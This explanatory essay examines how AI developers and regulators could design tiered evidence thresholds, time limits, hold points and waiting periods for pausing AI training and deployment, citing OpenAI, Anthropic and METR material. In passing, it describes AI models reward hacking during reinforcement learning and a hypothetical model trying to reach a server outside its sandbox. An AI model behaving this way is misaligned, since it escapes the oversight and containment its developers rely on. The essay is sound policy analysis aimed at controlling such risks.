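# Tiered evidence thresholds and time limits for pausing AI work

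## What a provisional stoppage is and what its evidence bars mean

A provisional stoppage is a halt to some or all work on an AI system, ordered before anyone has established that a hazard exists and with the intention of reviewing it later. It can apply to training a model, using it inside the company that built it, or releasing it to the public. One family of designs sets two evidence bars. Weak evidence is enough to meet the first bar, which allows a brief stop, but continuing the stop past a fixed review deadline requires stronger evidence that meets the second bar.

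The design addresses a timing problem. A warning during AI development is usually ambiguous when it arrives. If a log shows a model trying to contact a server it should not contact, the model may be escaping its enclosure, or somebody may have written a bad test. Telling the two apart can take days, and if the danger is real, the harm may come first, so a developer that waits for proof may act too late. Stopping for every odd log entry may leave little time for work, and if most odd entries have harmless explanations, nearly all of the stops will be false alarms. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acted on this kind of evidence when it paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after a security incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* called it "preliminary evidence" about an upcoming model.

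### The work that gets stopped

A training run is the long computation that makes a model more capable by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the first phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In a later phase, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. RL can go wrong in ways that pre-training mostly can't. The model may learn to get high scores by unintended and sometimes risky means, which researchers call reward hacking. The model also often runs code and uses tools during RL, inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), so it can do damage before its release.

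During a training run, engineers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. If they halt the run, they can later restart it from the last checkpoint, so a stoppage loses time and the use of expensive hardware but little of the training already done. Investigators can also test a checkpoint while the run is paused. OpenAI's guidelines for RL recommend using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the company's sandboxes and find the gaps, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

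An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two kinds, which differ in the strength of the evidence they provide. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests of proxies, with a preset score that indicates a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. "Deep dives" are slower and can include human experts attacking the model or laboratory biology studies. A worrying score on a scalable evaluation can lead the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of its leaders, to ask for a deep dive. The framework treats any single capability test as a lower bound, because better prompting or tools may draw out more later. A worrying result should therefore carry more weight than a reassuring one.

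Training is followed by internal use and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research in sandboxes, practical work by employees, and availability to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. A planned review like this works as a hold point, which work may not pass until a named party approves, even if nothing looks wrong. A provisional stoppage, by contrast, needs a warning. It can apply to one stage while the rest continue, in which case it is a partial stoppage. OpenAI imposed one when it paused internal access to a model after seeing failures that, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

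### One stopped run, from start to finish

Suppose a company is three weeks into an RL run. The times and rules below are invented to illustrate the five parts of the design, in the order they come up.

1. Monday, 11 p.m., the trigger and the first bar. A monitoring program flags a model that may have tried to reach a server outside its sandbox. The company's rule lets the engineer on call stop the run if she has a specific reason to suspect an escape attempt. She has one, and she stops it.
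2. Monday to Thursday, the clock. The rule gives the stop 72 hours. Investigators read the logs and replay the task from the last checkpoint to see whether the model does the same thing again.
3. Thursday, 11 p.m., the second bar. This is the review deadline. To keep the run stopped, the reviewers must find that an escape attempt was more likely than not.
4. The same evening, the expiry default. Perhaps the replays came out mixed, or the reviewers never managed to meet. The rule has to have settled in advance what happens then: the run restarts, or it stays stopped.
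5. Afterwards, the exit test. If the reviewers did find that an attempt was likely, the run stays stopped until it meets stated conditions. Here the engineers must have closed the route out, and the model must fail to find another one in a repeat test.

If the company dropped the second bar, it could extend the stop every 72 hours using only Monday's log entry as evidence (rolling renewal). If it dropped the expiry default, the outcome would depend on whether a reviewer happened to be absent.

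OpenAI described a rule in August 2026 that combines several of these parts. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity. The first bar is thus a likely violation that the teams have not conclusively ruled out, and the default is to stop. The time limit applies before the stop, not after it as in the invented case, so the activity can continue while people check. OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the concerning activity surfacing in its monitoring. If both steps take the full time, the pause comes an hour after the activity surfaces.

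### A ladder of evidence

"Reason to suspect" and "more likely than not" are terms from law, where courts and police have long had to act on evidence of different strengths. The usual grades appear below, from weakest to strongest, with the average probability that American judges gave each. The figures come from *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), which asked 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, to put percentages on six standards between 2007 and 2012. The standard deviation measures how far the judges' answers spread around the average.

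| Standard | What it requires | Typical legal use | Judges' average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to suspect (US: reasonable articulable suspicion) | Specific facts that point to a possibility; a hunch won't do | A brief police stop | 42.1% (22.5) |
| Reasonable grounds to believe (US: probable cause) | Facts on which a reasonable person could believe it | An arrest or a search | 49.7% (16.6) |
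| Prima facie case | Evidence that would be enough if the other side had no answer | Letting a claim go forward | Not in the survey |
| Balance of probabilities (US: preponderance of the evidence) | More likely than not | Ordinary civil claims | 54.4% (5.4) |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Ending a parent's rights over a child | 73.4% (10.6) |

Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, is higher than all of these, at 90.1%. A prima facie case is hard to rank because it describes one side's evidence before the other side has replied, and its strength depends on the reply. It is placed in the middle more by convention than by measurement.

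The percentages are rough, and the law gives none for most of these standards. The US Supreme Court has held that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Despite its name, probable cause does not require that the belief be more likely true than false. Only the balance of probabilities has a number more or less built into its wording, which is anything over one half. For clear and convincing evidence, the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* uses the phrase "highly probable" and adds that just over fifty percent would not be enough.

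Judges' disagreement about the weaker standards matters most for a first bar. For reasonable suspicion, one standard deviation either side of the average runs from about 20% to about 65%, so two conscientious people could apply the same words to the same log and disagree about whether to stop the run. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* compares its results with an earlier survey of federal judges, which put the average for suspicion at 30.9%, about eleven points lower. The newer survey used a convenience sample of judges at training conferences, so its exact averages deserve little trust. Its finding that judges' answers vary more for the vague standards than for the trial standards is easier to believe.

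The table also shows that the judges' averages for probable cause and the balance of probabilities are less than five points apart, although the two are different tests in law. If a company chose "reasonable grounds" for its first bar and "balance of probabilities" for its second, its reviewers might treat them as the same test, and the review deadline would then change very little. On these averages, a first bar of "reason to suspect" and a second of "clear and convincing evidence" would be about 31 points apart.

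The experimental evidence is mixed on whether it helps to write numbers into a stopping rule. In mock trials with students, rewording the legal definition of the burden of proof had no effect on verdicts in two studies, while giving the standard as 51, 71 or 91 percent did, with more acquittals at the higher figures. Other experiments did find effects from wording. In research on climate reports, readers took "very likely" to mean 65 to 75 percent when it was meant to indicate over 90, and the researchers concluded that words and figures together worked best. Nobody can calculate the probability of a new kind of hazard to within a few points, and one American judge dismissed the effort to quantify reasonable doubt as "a search for fool's gold". But even an imprecise figure, such as "about one chance in five", can still help different reviewers on different nights apply roughly the same bar.

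### Who has to prove it

An evidence rule consists of a bar and a burden of proof. The burden of proof determines whether the side that wants to stop must show a hazard or the side that wants to proceed must show there isn't one.

Let *p* be the probability that reviewers assign to the hazard and *b* the bar. If those who want to stop bear the burden of proof, work stops when *p* is at least *b*. If those who want to proceed bear it, they must show to the same standard that the hazard is absent, so work stops when 1 − *p* is less than *b*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − *b*. If clear and convincing evidence means a probability of 73%, a stop requires at least a 73% chance of a hazard under the first arrangement and more than 27% under the second. Moving the burden therefore lowers the stopping point by 46 percentage points. Leaving the burden on those who want to stop and lowering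 the bar to the balance of probabilities, at 54%, would lower it by only 19.

The size of the shift is 2*b* − 1, so it grows with the standard. At exactly one half, moving the burden affects only ties. Below one half, moving it to the developer makes the rule less cautious. A developer that needs only "reason to suspect" that its model is safe, at 42%, could continue until the chance of a hazard passed 58%. Moving the burden to the developer therefore makes a rule more cautious only if the standard is demanding.

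The arithmetic assumes that reviewers can estimate a probability. Early in a stoppage they may have almost no evidence, and then the burden of proof decides the outcome, because the side that carries it loses if it has no evidence. The burden also affects who looks for evidence. The developer holds the model, the logs and the hardware, so a regulator that must prove the hazard depends on the developer, which has little to gain from a thorough search. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to search, since every question it leaves untested counts against restarting. The drawback is that no existing test could rule out some hazards, so a stoppage under this rule might never end.

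Developers' own policies place the burden of proof differently at different stages. A developer safety framework is a company's standing policy on the dangerous capabilities it watches for and the safeguards each requires. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the model evaluation organisation METR, such policies also set conditions for halting development and release if the safeguards are inadequate. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, someone must first make the case that a model has crossed a threshold, using test scores and overall judgment. The burden then shifts to the case for proceeding. A model at the "High" level may be released only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. For "Critical" capability, such as building working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help, the company must halt further development until it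 has specified adequate safeguards, with no time limit on the halt.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The argument starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, which puts the burden on the developer. The developer must state the objectives, explain why the system meets them, give evidence for that reasoning, and specify the scope within which all of this holds. A safety case covers one system, whereas a framework covers a whole company. If the safety case relies on the framework's thresholds, it must also justify them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a very similar definition and requires the argument to be defensible.

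Buhl and colleagues' sample objective treats a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. This figure is part of the claim to be proved, so reviewers still need a standard of proof, which sets how sure they must be that the claim is true. For example, a rule could require clear and convincing evidence that the yearly risk is below one in ten million. Reviewers who were 73% sure of that would still see a 27% chance that the risk was at least that high, possibly much higher.

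Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, and critics say they can give false assurance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. The financial journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under the guidelines, a colleague who did not help write the case writes a dissent looking for its flaws, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Giving every reviewer a veto raises the evidence bar in practice, because the case has to persuade the most doubtful reviewer. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την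 υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. The proposal does not specify how this requirement would be enforced.

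## Why a longer stoppage should need stronger evidence

A long stoppage does more harm than a short one, so it takes a higher probability of real danger to justify it. Weather forecasters reason the same way when they advise people on precautions. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, take a case in which a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so someone using the forecast should act whenever the probability of bad weather is above 10%. Suppose a road authority faces the same ratio when deciding whether to grit the roads against ice. If it gritted on 100 nights with a 15% chance of ice, it would do so unnecessarily on about 85 of them and still lose less overall than if it had left the roads untreated.

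### The break-even probability

For a stoppage, the cost of the precaution grows with its length. Let *k* be the cost of stopping and restarting, which is the same however long the stop lasts, *c* the cost of each day, and *d* the number of days. Let *L* be the harm that follows if the hazard is real and nobody stops, and *a* the share of that harm that the stop averts. If the hazard has probability *p*, the stop averts harm worth *p·a·L* on average and costs *k + c·d*. The two sides are equal when

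*p* = (*k* + *c·d*) / (*a·L*)

This is the break-even probability. Below it, carrying on is cheaper on average, and above it, stopping is.

To illustrate how the evidence threshold changes with the length of a stoppage, suppose that stopping and restarting work costs $2 million, each day of the stoppage costs another $5 million, and the stoppage would avert half of a possible $10 billion harm.

| Length of stop | Cost | Break-even probability |
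|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $7 million | 0.14% |
| 30 days | $152 million | 3.04% |
| 180 days | $902 million | 18.04% |

Each extra day raises the required probability by a tenth of a percentage point, and the half-year stop requires almost 130 times the probability that the one-day stop does. If the harm were ten times larger, all three percentages would be a tenth as large, but their ratios would stay the same.

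These bars are far below the legal standards, even the judges' average of 42% for reasonable suspicion. This is partly because the harm is so large and partly because the bars apply to a different claim. The reviewers of the Monday-night log entry were judging whether the model had tried to escape, whereas *p* is the probability that carrying on would lead to the $10 billion harm. If there is a 60% chance that the model tried to escape, and one attempt in twenty would lead to such a harm, then *p* is 3%, just below the bar for a fresh 30-day stop. A company that writes its bars in legal language therefore has to specify which claim they apply to.

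### What a short stop can achieve

The formula is flawed because *a* was one half for every length of stop. If a one-day stop averted as much harm as a 180-day stop, nobody would have a reason to stop for longer than a day. In practice, a one-day stop averts very little by itself. It interrupts any harm already under way, but if the engineers restart the same run the next morning, the hazard returns. Beyond that interruption, a short stop averts harm only if people learn something during it and then act differently.

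Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts this condition into a model of a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Risk appears in the model as a hazard that adds up over time, and a total of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Let *m* be the rate at which safety research adds protection during a pause, *A* the total hazard that still lies ahead, and *w* the monthly hazard from the current model while the laboratory waits. If the laboratory later resumes the path it was on, a short extra pause reduces the total hazard at a monthly rate of

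*mA* − *w*

With no learning, *m* is zero and each month of pausing only adds risk, because people go on using the current model.

Gan's scenario covers 18 months of very fast AI progress. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 (a 75% chance of catastrophe) and *w* is about 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of hazard. If the laboratory also moves the idle research computers to safety work, a month removes 0.255. By month 15.9, an ordinary pause stops reducing hazard and starts adding to it, because the current model has become dangerous to operate and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. The inputs come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not as estimates, so the months are not predictions. However, *w* matters for any stoppage, and the break-even formula leaves it out. If a company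 halts training because it distrusts a model, but its staff keep using that model, the company is still exposed to it.

Some things can't be learned by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, in which understanding improves with time while the technology stays at the same scale, from learning by doing, in which people learn more by scaling it up. Waiting delays the benefits, while scaling up risks expanding a dangerous technology that nobody can scale back. In the paper's model, restraint has an option value because if bad news arrives later, the developer hasn't yet taken the step it would regret. That value should be greater for the release of an AI model's parameters, which nobody can recall, than for a training run, which engineers can halt again later.

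Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The letter seems premature to them in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling. They wrote this in June 2026, before the security incident that led OpenAI to pause part of its training that summer, and their claim about harm would be harder to make now. Their point about learning still counts against long pauses that start before there is much to study. Investigators can get some of both kinds of learning by testing a saved checkpoint during a stoppage.

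### Investigating first

In a tiered stop, a company uses the early days, which cost less, to find out whether a longer stop is worthwhile. Using the same invented costs, suppose that after a warning there is a 1% probability that the hazard is real. The company stops for three days to investigate. If the hazard is real, the investigators find it 80% of the time. If it is not, they wrongly report one 10% of the time. If the result is positive, the company extends the stop by 30 days. If it is negative, work restarts.

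Of 10,000 such warnings, 100 involve a real hazard, and the investigators find 80 of those. They also report a hazard in 990 of the 9,900 harmless cases. Only 80 of the 1,070 positive results are therefore correct, so a positive result raises the probability of a real hazard from 1% to 7.5%. A negative result lowers it to 0.22%, because 20 of the 8,930 negative results are missed hazards.

The company has already paid to stop, so another 30 days cost $150 million and break even at 3%. The longer stop is worthwhile at 7.5%, but not at 0.22% or the original 1%.

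The average results of the plans are as follows.

| Plan | Cost | Harm averted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Three days, then 30 more if positive; 80% detection | $33 million | $40 million | +$7 million |
| The same plan with 60% detection | $33 million | $30 million | −$3 million |
| Immediate 30-day stop | $152 million | $50 million | −$102 million |

The immediate stop averts the most harm because it leaves no chance for an investigation to miss a real hazard. But it also halts work for a month after every false alarm, and 99 in 100 warnings are false alarms. The tiered stop lasts 6.2 days on average.

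The tiered plan's margin is thin, and it disappears if the detection rate falls below about 66% or if investigators wrongly report a hazard in more than about 15% of harmless cases. The case for a brief pause therefore depends on what investigators can learn during it. A company that pauses for three days with no test to run loses $17 million each time, even if it has good reasons to worry.

### The price of finding out

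In decision theory, the value of information is the most that someone should pay for it before making a choice. Without an investigation, the best choice at 1% is to carry on. With one, the company averts $40 million in harm and spends an average of $16 million on the longer stops, so the investigation is worth $24 million, which is more than its $17 million cost. At 60% detection, it is worth only $14 million, so the company should not buy it.

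The value of the investigation also limits how long the first stop should last. After the $2 million restart cost, $24 million pays for 4.4 days. Even an investigation that found every hazard and never reported a false one would be worth $48.5 million, which pays for a little over nine days after the restart cost. An investigation that gives positive results equally often whether or not there is a hazard doesn't justify any stop.

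By the same calculation, with 80% detection, the tiered stop is worthwhile once the probability of a hazard after the initial warning exceeds about 0.8%. Up to about 11%, the company should investigate before committing to the longer stop. Above that, the investigation is no longer worth its delay and cost, and the company does better to stop for 30 days immediately, assuming that the longer stop averts half the harm without the initial investigation.

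Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, developed a general method of this kind for quality control in factories. In his sequential test, an inspector looks at the evidence after every item and accepts the batch, rejects it, or tests another item. An inspector who has to test a fixed number of items must test them all, even when the answer is obvious early on. Clinical trials use stopping boundaries that follow the same idea as Wald's test.

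In the example, a positive result is eight times as likely with a hazard as without one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of a hazard by eight, from 1:99 to 8:99. This gives the same 7.5% probability as before, which is enough for 30 more days of stoppage but far short of the 18% needed for 180 more. A second positive result, from a different test of the same quality, would multiply the odds by eight again and raise the probability to 39%. If the second result were negative, the probability would fall to 1.8% and work should restart.

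The multiplication is valid only if the second test provides new evidence. Replaying the same task from the same checkpoint may just repeat the first test's mistake. Rolling renewal is worse because it counts the original warning again at every deadline, even though the initial 1% already includes it.

How good an investigation must be depends on how rare real hazards are. For weather warnings, Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, compares the hit rate, the share of real events that a warning precedes, with the false alarm rate, the share of non-events that get a warning anyway. Let *r* be the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents, and *s* the share of cases in which the event occurs. Warnings do better on average than never acting only if

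hit rate / false alarm rate > [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *s*) / *s*]

For the 30-day extension, *r* is 3% and *s* is 1%, so the ratio must exceed 3.1. Investigators who detect 80% of real hazards have a ratio of 8, and those who detect 60% have a ratio of 6. Both ratios are high enough, but the 60% plan still lost money because this investigation costs $17 million, while Stephenson's warnings are free. If only one warning in a thousand were real, the required ratio would be 31. An investigation that wrongly reports a hazard in a tenth of harmless cases could not reach that, because even perfect detection would give it a ratio of only 10.

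Tests of AI systems may be much cruder than this, and on real models they are often inconclusive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a developer that already has a system of roughly human-level ability and must decide when to deploy it fully. In this model, a test returns "fail" with a probability equal to the system's true risk of catastrophe, so a fail is 19 times as likely at 95% risk as at 5%, but only twice as likely at 20% as at 10%. Such tests mostly separate "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones. Even so, Bostrom finds that a policy that responds to results does better than a launch date fixed in advance, since the developer can launch early after repeated passes and wait after repeated fails. He adds that this depends on decision-makers being willing to change their plans based on the results.

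Bostrom also assumes that safety work on such a system goes very fast for the first weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slows, because researchers solve the easier problems first. If progress during a stopped training run follows a similar curve, researchers learn less from each later day, though it delays the work as much as an early one. That would be a second reason to ask for more evidence before prolonging a stop. But nobody has measured the curve, and some investigations may make little progress until new tools or outside experts arrive.

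### Restart costs, rivals and the value of a life

High restart costs weaken the case for short stops. If restarting cost $50 million instead of $2 million, a one-day stop would break even at a probability of 1.1% instead of 0.14%, while the bar for 180 days would rise only from 18% to 19%. The tiered plan would lose $41 million at a 1% probability and would need a first bar of about 2.1%. The second bar would stay at 3%, because by then the company has already spent the restart money. At a restart cost of about $87 million, the two bars would meet, leaving no case for tiers on these figures. Companies can partly address this problem by saving checkpoints often and halting only the suspect activity, both of which make restarting cheaper.

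Most developers worry more about rivals, which keep training while one company investigates. But a longer stop erodes more of a company's lead, so this objection applies mainly to long stops. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's frontier development halted. Three days is less than 1% of that year, and 180 days is about half. If customers began to leave after the first month and the daily cost doubled to $10 million, the bar for 180 days would rise from 18% to 33%, while the bar for stops of a month or less would not change. Competition therefore strengthens the case for a higher second bar.

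This doesn't solve the problem, because competing companies in the same country may be only weeks apart and repeated stops add up. About 60 warnings, at 6.2 days each, would use the whole year. A careless rival could also cause the harm that the stop was meant to prevent. If that possibility cut the share of harm averted from a half to a quarter, every break-even probability would double, and the tiered plan would lose $13 million at 1%. Such a company needs a higher first threshold or an agreement that its rivals will stop too.

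The strongest objection is that $10 billion seems too low an estimate of the harm from a catastrophe. If the harm is $1 trillion, a 180-day stop breaks even at a probability of 0.18%, and a 1% warning justifies an immediate 30-day stop, which then beats the tiered plan by almost $900 million. The tiered plan does worse because it lets work restart after a negative result, and one real hazard in five gets through. On these figures, the immediate stop becomes the better choice when the harm exceeds about $120 billion. At $1 trillion, longer stops still need a higher probability than shorter ones, but all the thresholds are so low that weak evidence may meet them.

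One response is to report risk and lost services separately, as Gan does, instead of converting everything into money. In the scenario, a year of safety research followed by development leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and loses 13% of the value of five years of services. Readers can judge that trade-off themselves. A company could likewise set separate limits on risk and delay, though someone would still have to estimate the risk.

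Another response, which Bostrom takes, is to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the deaths that a delay would allow. About 170,000 people die every day, and an advanced AI might save many of them. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is still a short pause of months or a few years. He counts only people alive today and assumes medicine that could raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. Someone who gives weight to future generations, or who doubts the medicine, would wait longer. In any case, pausing one ordinary training run for a month wouldn't delay such medicine by much.

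Stephenson's work suggests a more modest change, which is to try to avoid very large losses instead of lowering the average loss. In an example where the event occurs once in 30 days and precautions cost a tenth of the loss, a false alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, while a rate of 23% best limits extreme losses. A developer that fears ruin more than expense should likewise accept more false alarms by setting a lower first threshold.

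Even with these changes, investigators still need to learn something during the pause. Both sides of Gan's condition measure hazard, not money, and a pause without learning still fails it. A trillion-dollar harm can be a good reason to stay stopped after one negative test, but it doesn't give investigators a new test to run on day 31. If they restart the same run unchanged after 180 days, the hazard will be the same as before.

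## Stops that need no warning sign: hold points and waiting periods

A tiered stop starts only when somebody notices a warning. If a dangerous model behaves well in its tests, or nobody reads the log in time, work continues. Engineers who build power stations, bridges and ships use hold points to deal with this problem, and place them where a mistake would become hard to find or undo.

### How an industrial hold point works

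Once a contractor has poured reinforced concrete, for example, nobody can easily see whether the steel bars inside it are the right size and in the right place, so the time to check is just before the pour.

Before construction starts, the contractor writes an inspection and test plan, a table that lists the operations in order, with the drawing or standard each must meet, the records to keep, and the people who will check the work. An "H" beside the steel inspection makes it a hold point. When the bars are nearly ready, the contractor gives the inspector written notice, often a day or two ahead. The inspector measures the bars against the drawings and, if they comply, signs a release. If they don't, the contractor fixes them and requests another inspection. The contractor can't pour the concrete without the signature, even if the inspector is late or ill.

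A "W" in the plan marks a witness point. The contractor gives the same notice as for a hold point, but if the inspector doesn't come at the agreed time, work may go on without her. At a hold point, the expiry default is to keep the work stopped. Hold points therefore suit work that will later be covered up, while witness points suit checks that someone can repeat.

Nuclear plants in the United States must follow the federal quality rules in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. Criterion X, on inspection, bars people from inspecting their own work. If a job needs mandatory hold points, its documents must identify them, and work may not pass one without the consent of the licence applicant's "designated representative", who acts for the plant's owner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects how well the system works but doesn't sign each release.

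Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) controls the release of some hold points itself. Its standard site licence allows it to bar a company from moving from one stage of construction to the next without its consent. At Hinkley Point C, the power station that the French company EDF is building in Somerset, ONR gave consent for the first safety-related concrete in March 2017 and for the base of the first reactor's buildings in late 2018. The builder has further hold points of its own, and ONR concentrates on those that matter most for safety. ONR can also require its consent before a reactor restarts after routine maintenance, even if the maintenance crew found nothing wrong.

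### Delays, waivers and skipped inspections

Some of the delay at a hold point is spent waiting for the inspector, and some is spent repairing what the inspector finds. The hold point itself causes only the waiting, since the faults would have needed repair anyway, usually at greater expense. The party that set the hold point can avoid the wait by waiving the inspection. NQA-1, a quality standard widely used in the US nuclear industry, allows this only if the consent to waive is recorded before work continues.

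Overall figures on skipped hold points are hard to find, because a skipped inspection is often discovered only after something else has gone wrong. At Hung Hom station in Hong Kong, for example, leaking water in 2018 led engineers to joints in a new railway tunnel where the steel bars were not properly connected, and the contractor had to rebuild them. The contractor was supposed to file a request form for each hold-point inspection, but a commission of inquiry that reported in 2020 heard that many forms were missing, including those for the defective joints. Engineers said that they had often inspected the steel and left the paperwork for later, but without the forms it was hard to establish which inspections had taken place.

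Work can also escape inspection because nobody records it. In September 2023, workers at a Boeing factory opened a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, on a new 737 so that others could repair rivets. According to US accident investigators, workers then closed the panel without the four bolts that should have secured it, and no inspector checked it because nobody had recorded that it was opened. The panel blew out in flight in January 2024.

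### What a planned stop does to the evidence

Work stops at a hold point without any evidence of a problem, and the contractor carries the burden of proof from the start. The inspection and test plan specifies in advance what counts as proof. If the drawing shows reinforcing bars 150 millimetres apart, two inspectors with a tape measure will normally agree on whether the bars comply.

Two evaluators may not agree at all on whether an AI model is deceiving them. An AI hold point has to depend either on contested judgments like that or on something easier to measure, such as the number of days since training ended or a test score. The proposals of late 2026 rely heavily on counts of days and test scores.

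A company also has to pay for a planned stop with every new model, including the harmless ones. Suppose that keeping a new model out of research costs $1 million a day, a fifth of the daily cost of the stopped training run in the earlier example, and that the wait would again avert half of a possible $10 billion harm. A 14-day wait then breaks even if 0.28% of new models would otherwise cause the harm, a 60-day wait at 1.2%, and a 90-day wait at 1.8%. These are rates among all new frontier models, because the stop applies to every model without waiting for a warning. In return, the company gets some protection against a dangerous model that no monitor has flagged.

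### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He instead asks Congress for risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier.

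The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build better ones. In its full form, each model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon. Part of the process already exists. METR, which had evaluators inside Anthropic from August to October, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, reports that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. It adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

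Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help make future frontier models more capable. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants people to have time to study a new model before it works on the next one. The stoppage is partial, since the company could still test the model and use it for safety research, and the waiting rule alone would not stop the company from selling it.

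A "qualified agency" could extend the wait, but Amodei sets no standard of evidence for doing so. In the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the agency has discretion to "increase it substantially". Amodei comes closer to a standard for a separate power to block the release, training or internal use of a model, which requires "an unacceptable risk to the public" and a defined administrative process. But he doesn't say how probable the risk would have to be. The law would therefore need a further standard of evidence, which the outline lacks.

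This omission matters because, as Amodei describes it, the company needs no release once the wait ends, on day 61 or day 91. If the agency has not acted by then, the model can start work on its successor. The company has to accept the initial delay without anyone justifying it, but the agency needs a reason to extend it. The waiting period therefore resembles a witness point, since an agency with too few staff could miss its chance to act. Congress could turn it into a hold point by requiring a signed release, but a slow agency could then hold up every company for months.

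Amodei has also suggested something nearer to a hold point. Under the checkpoint system described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a set capability threshold could not advance or go into use until its developer supplied evidence that it had specific safety properties, however long that took.

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic's lobbyists had been pitching Congress a draft bill with a much less cautious rule. As Tech Trenches describes the leaked text, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The government would bear the entire burden of proof, even for a brief stop.

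### Anthropic's 14 days and a more detailed design

Anthropic is trying a shorter, self-imposed wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to improve the capabilities of later ones. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers the wait a small first step, and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he may lengthen it. The company separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

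A rule like this needs an exact starting point, because training produces many checkpoints and "after training" could mean after any of several of them. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post published nearly three weeks before Amodei's essay, proposes that developers file a hash of each checkpoint with an outside auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact parameters, so the auditor could tell if the developer later swapped in a different model. The waiting period would start when the developer files the hash, and until it ends the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks, memory or groups of agents, take longer to show up.

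Her rule allows the developer to keep training the same model during the wait. She considered blocking that too, but thought it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The wait would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was below this threshold would face a penalty.

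The auditor may also release a new checkpoint early in an emergency, if a harmful model is already causing damage and the checkpoint could counter it. The exception covers only that checkpoint and that incident, and a standards body or the legislature must later confirm or revoke the decision. This resembles an industrial waiver, but adds a second review.

### OpenAI's gate and its capability thresholds

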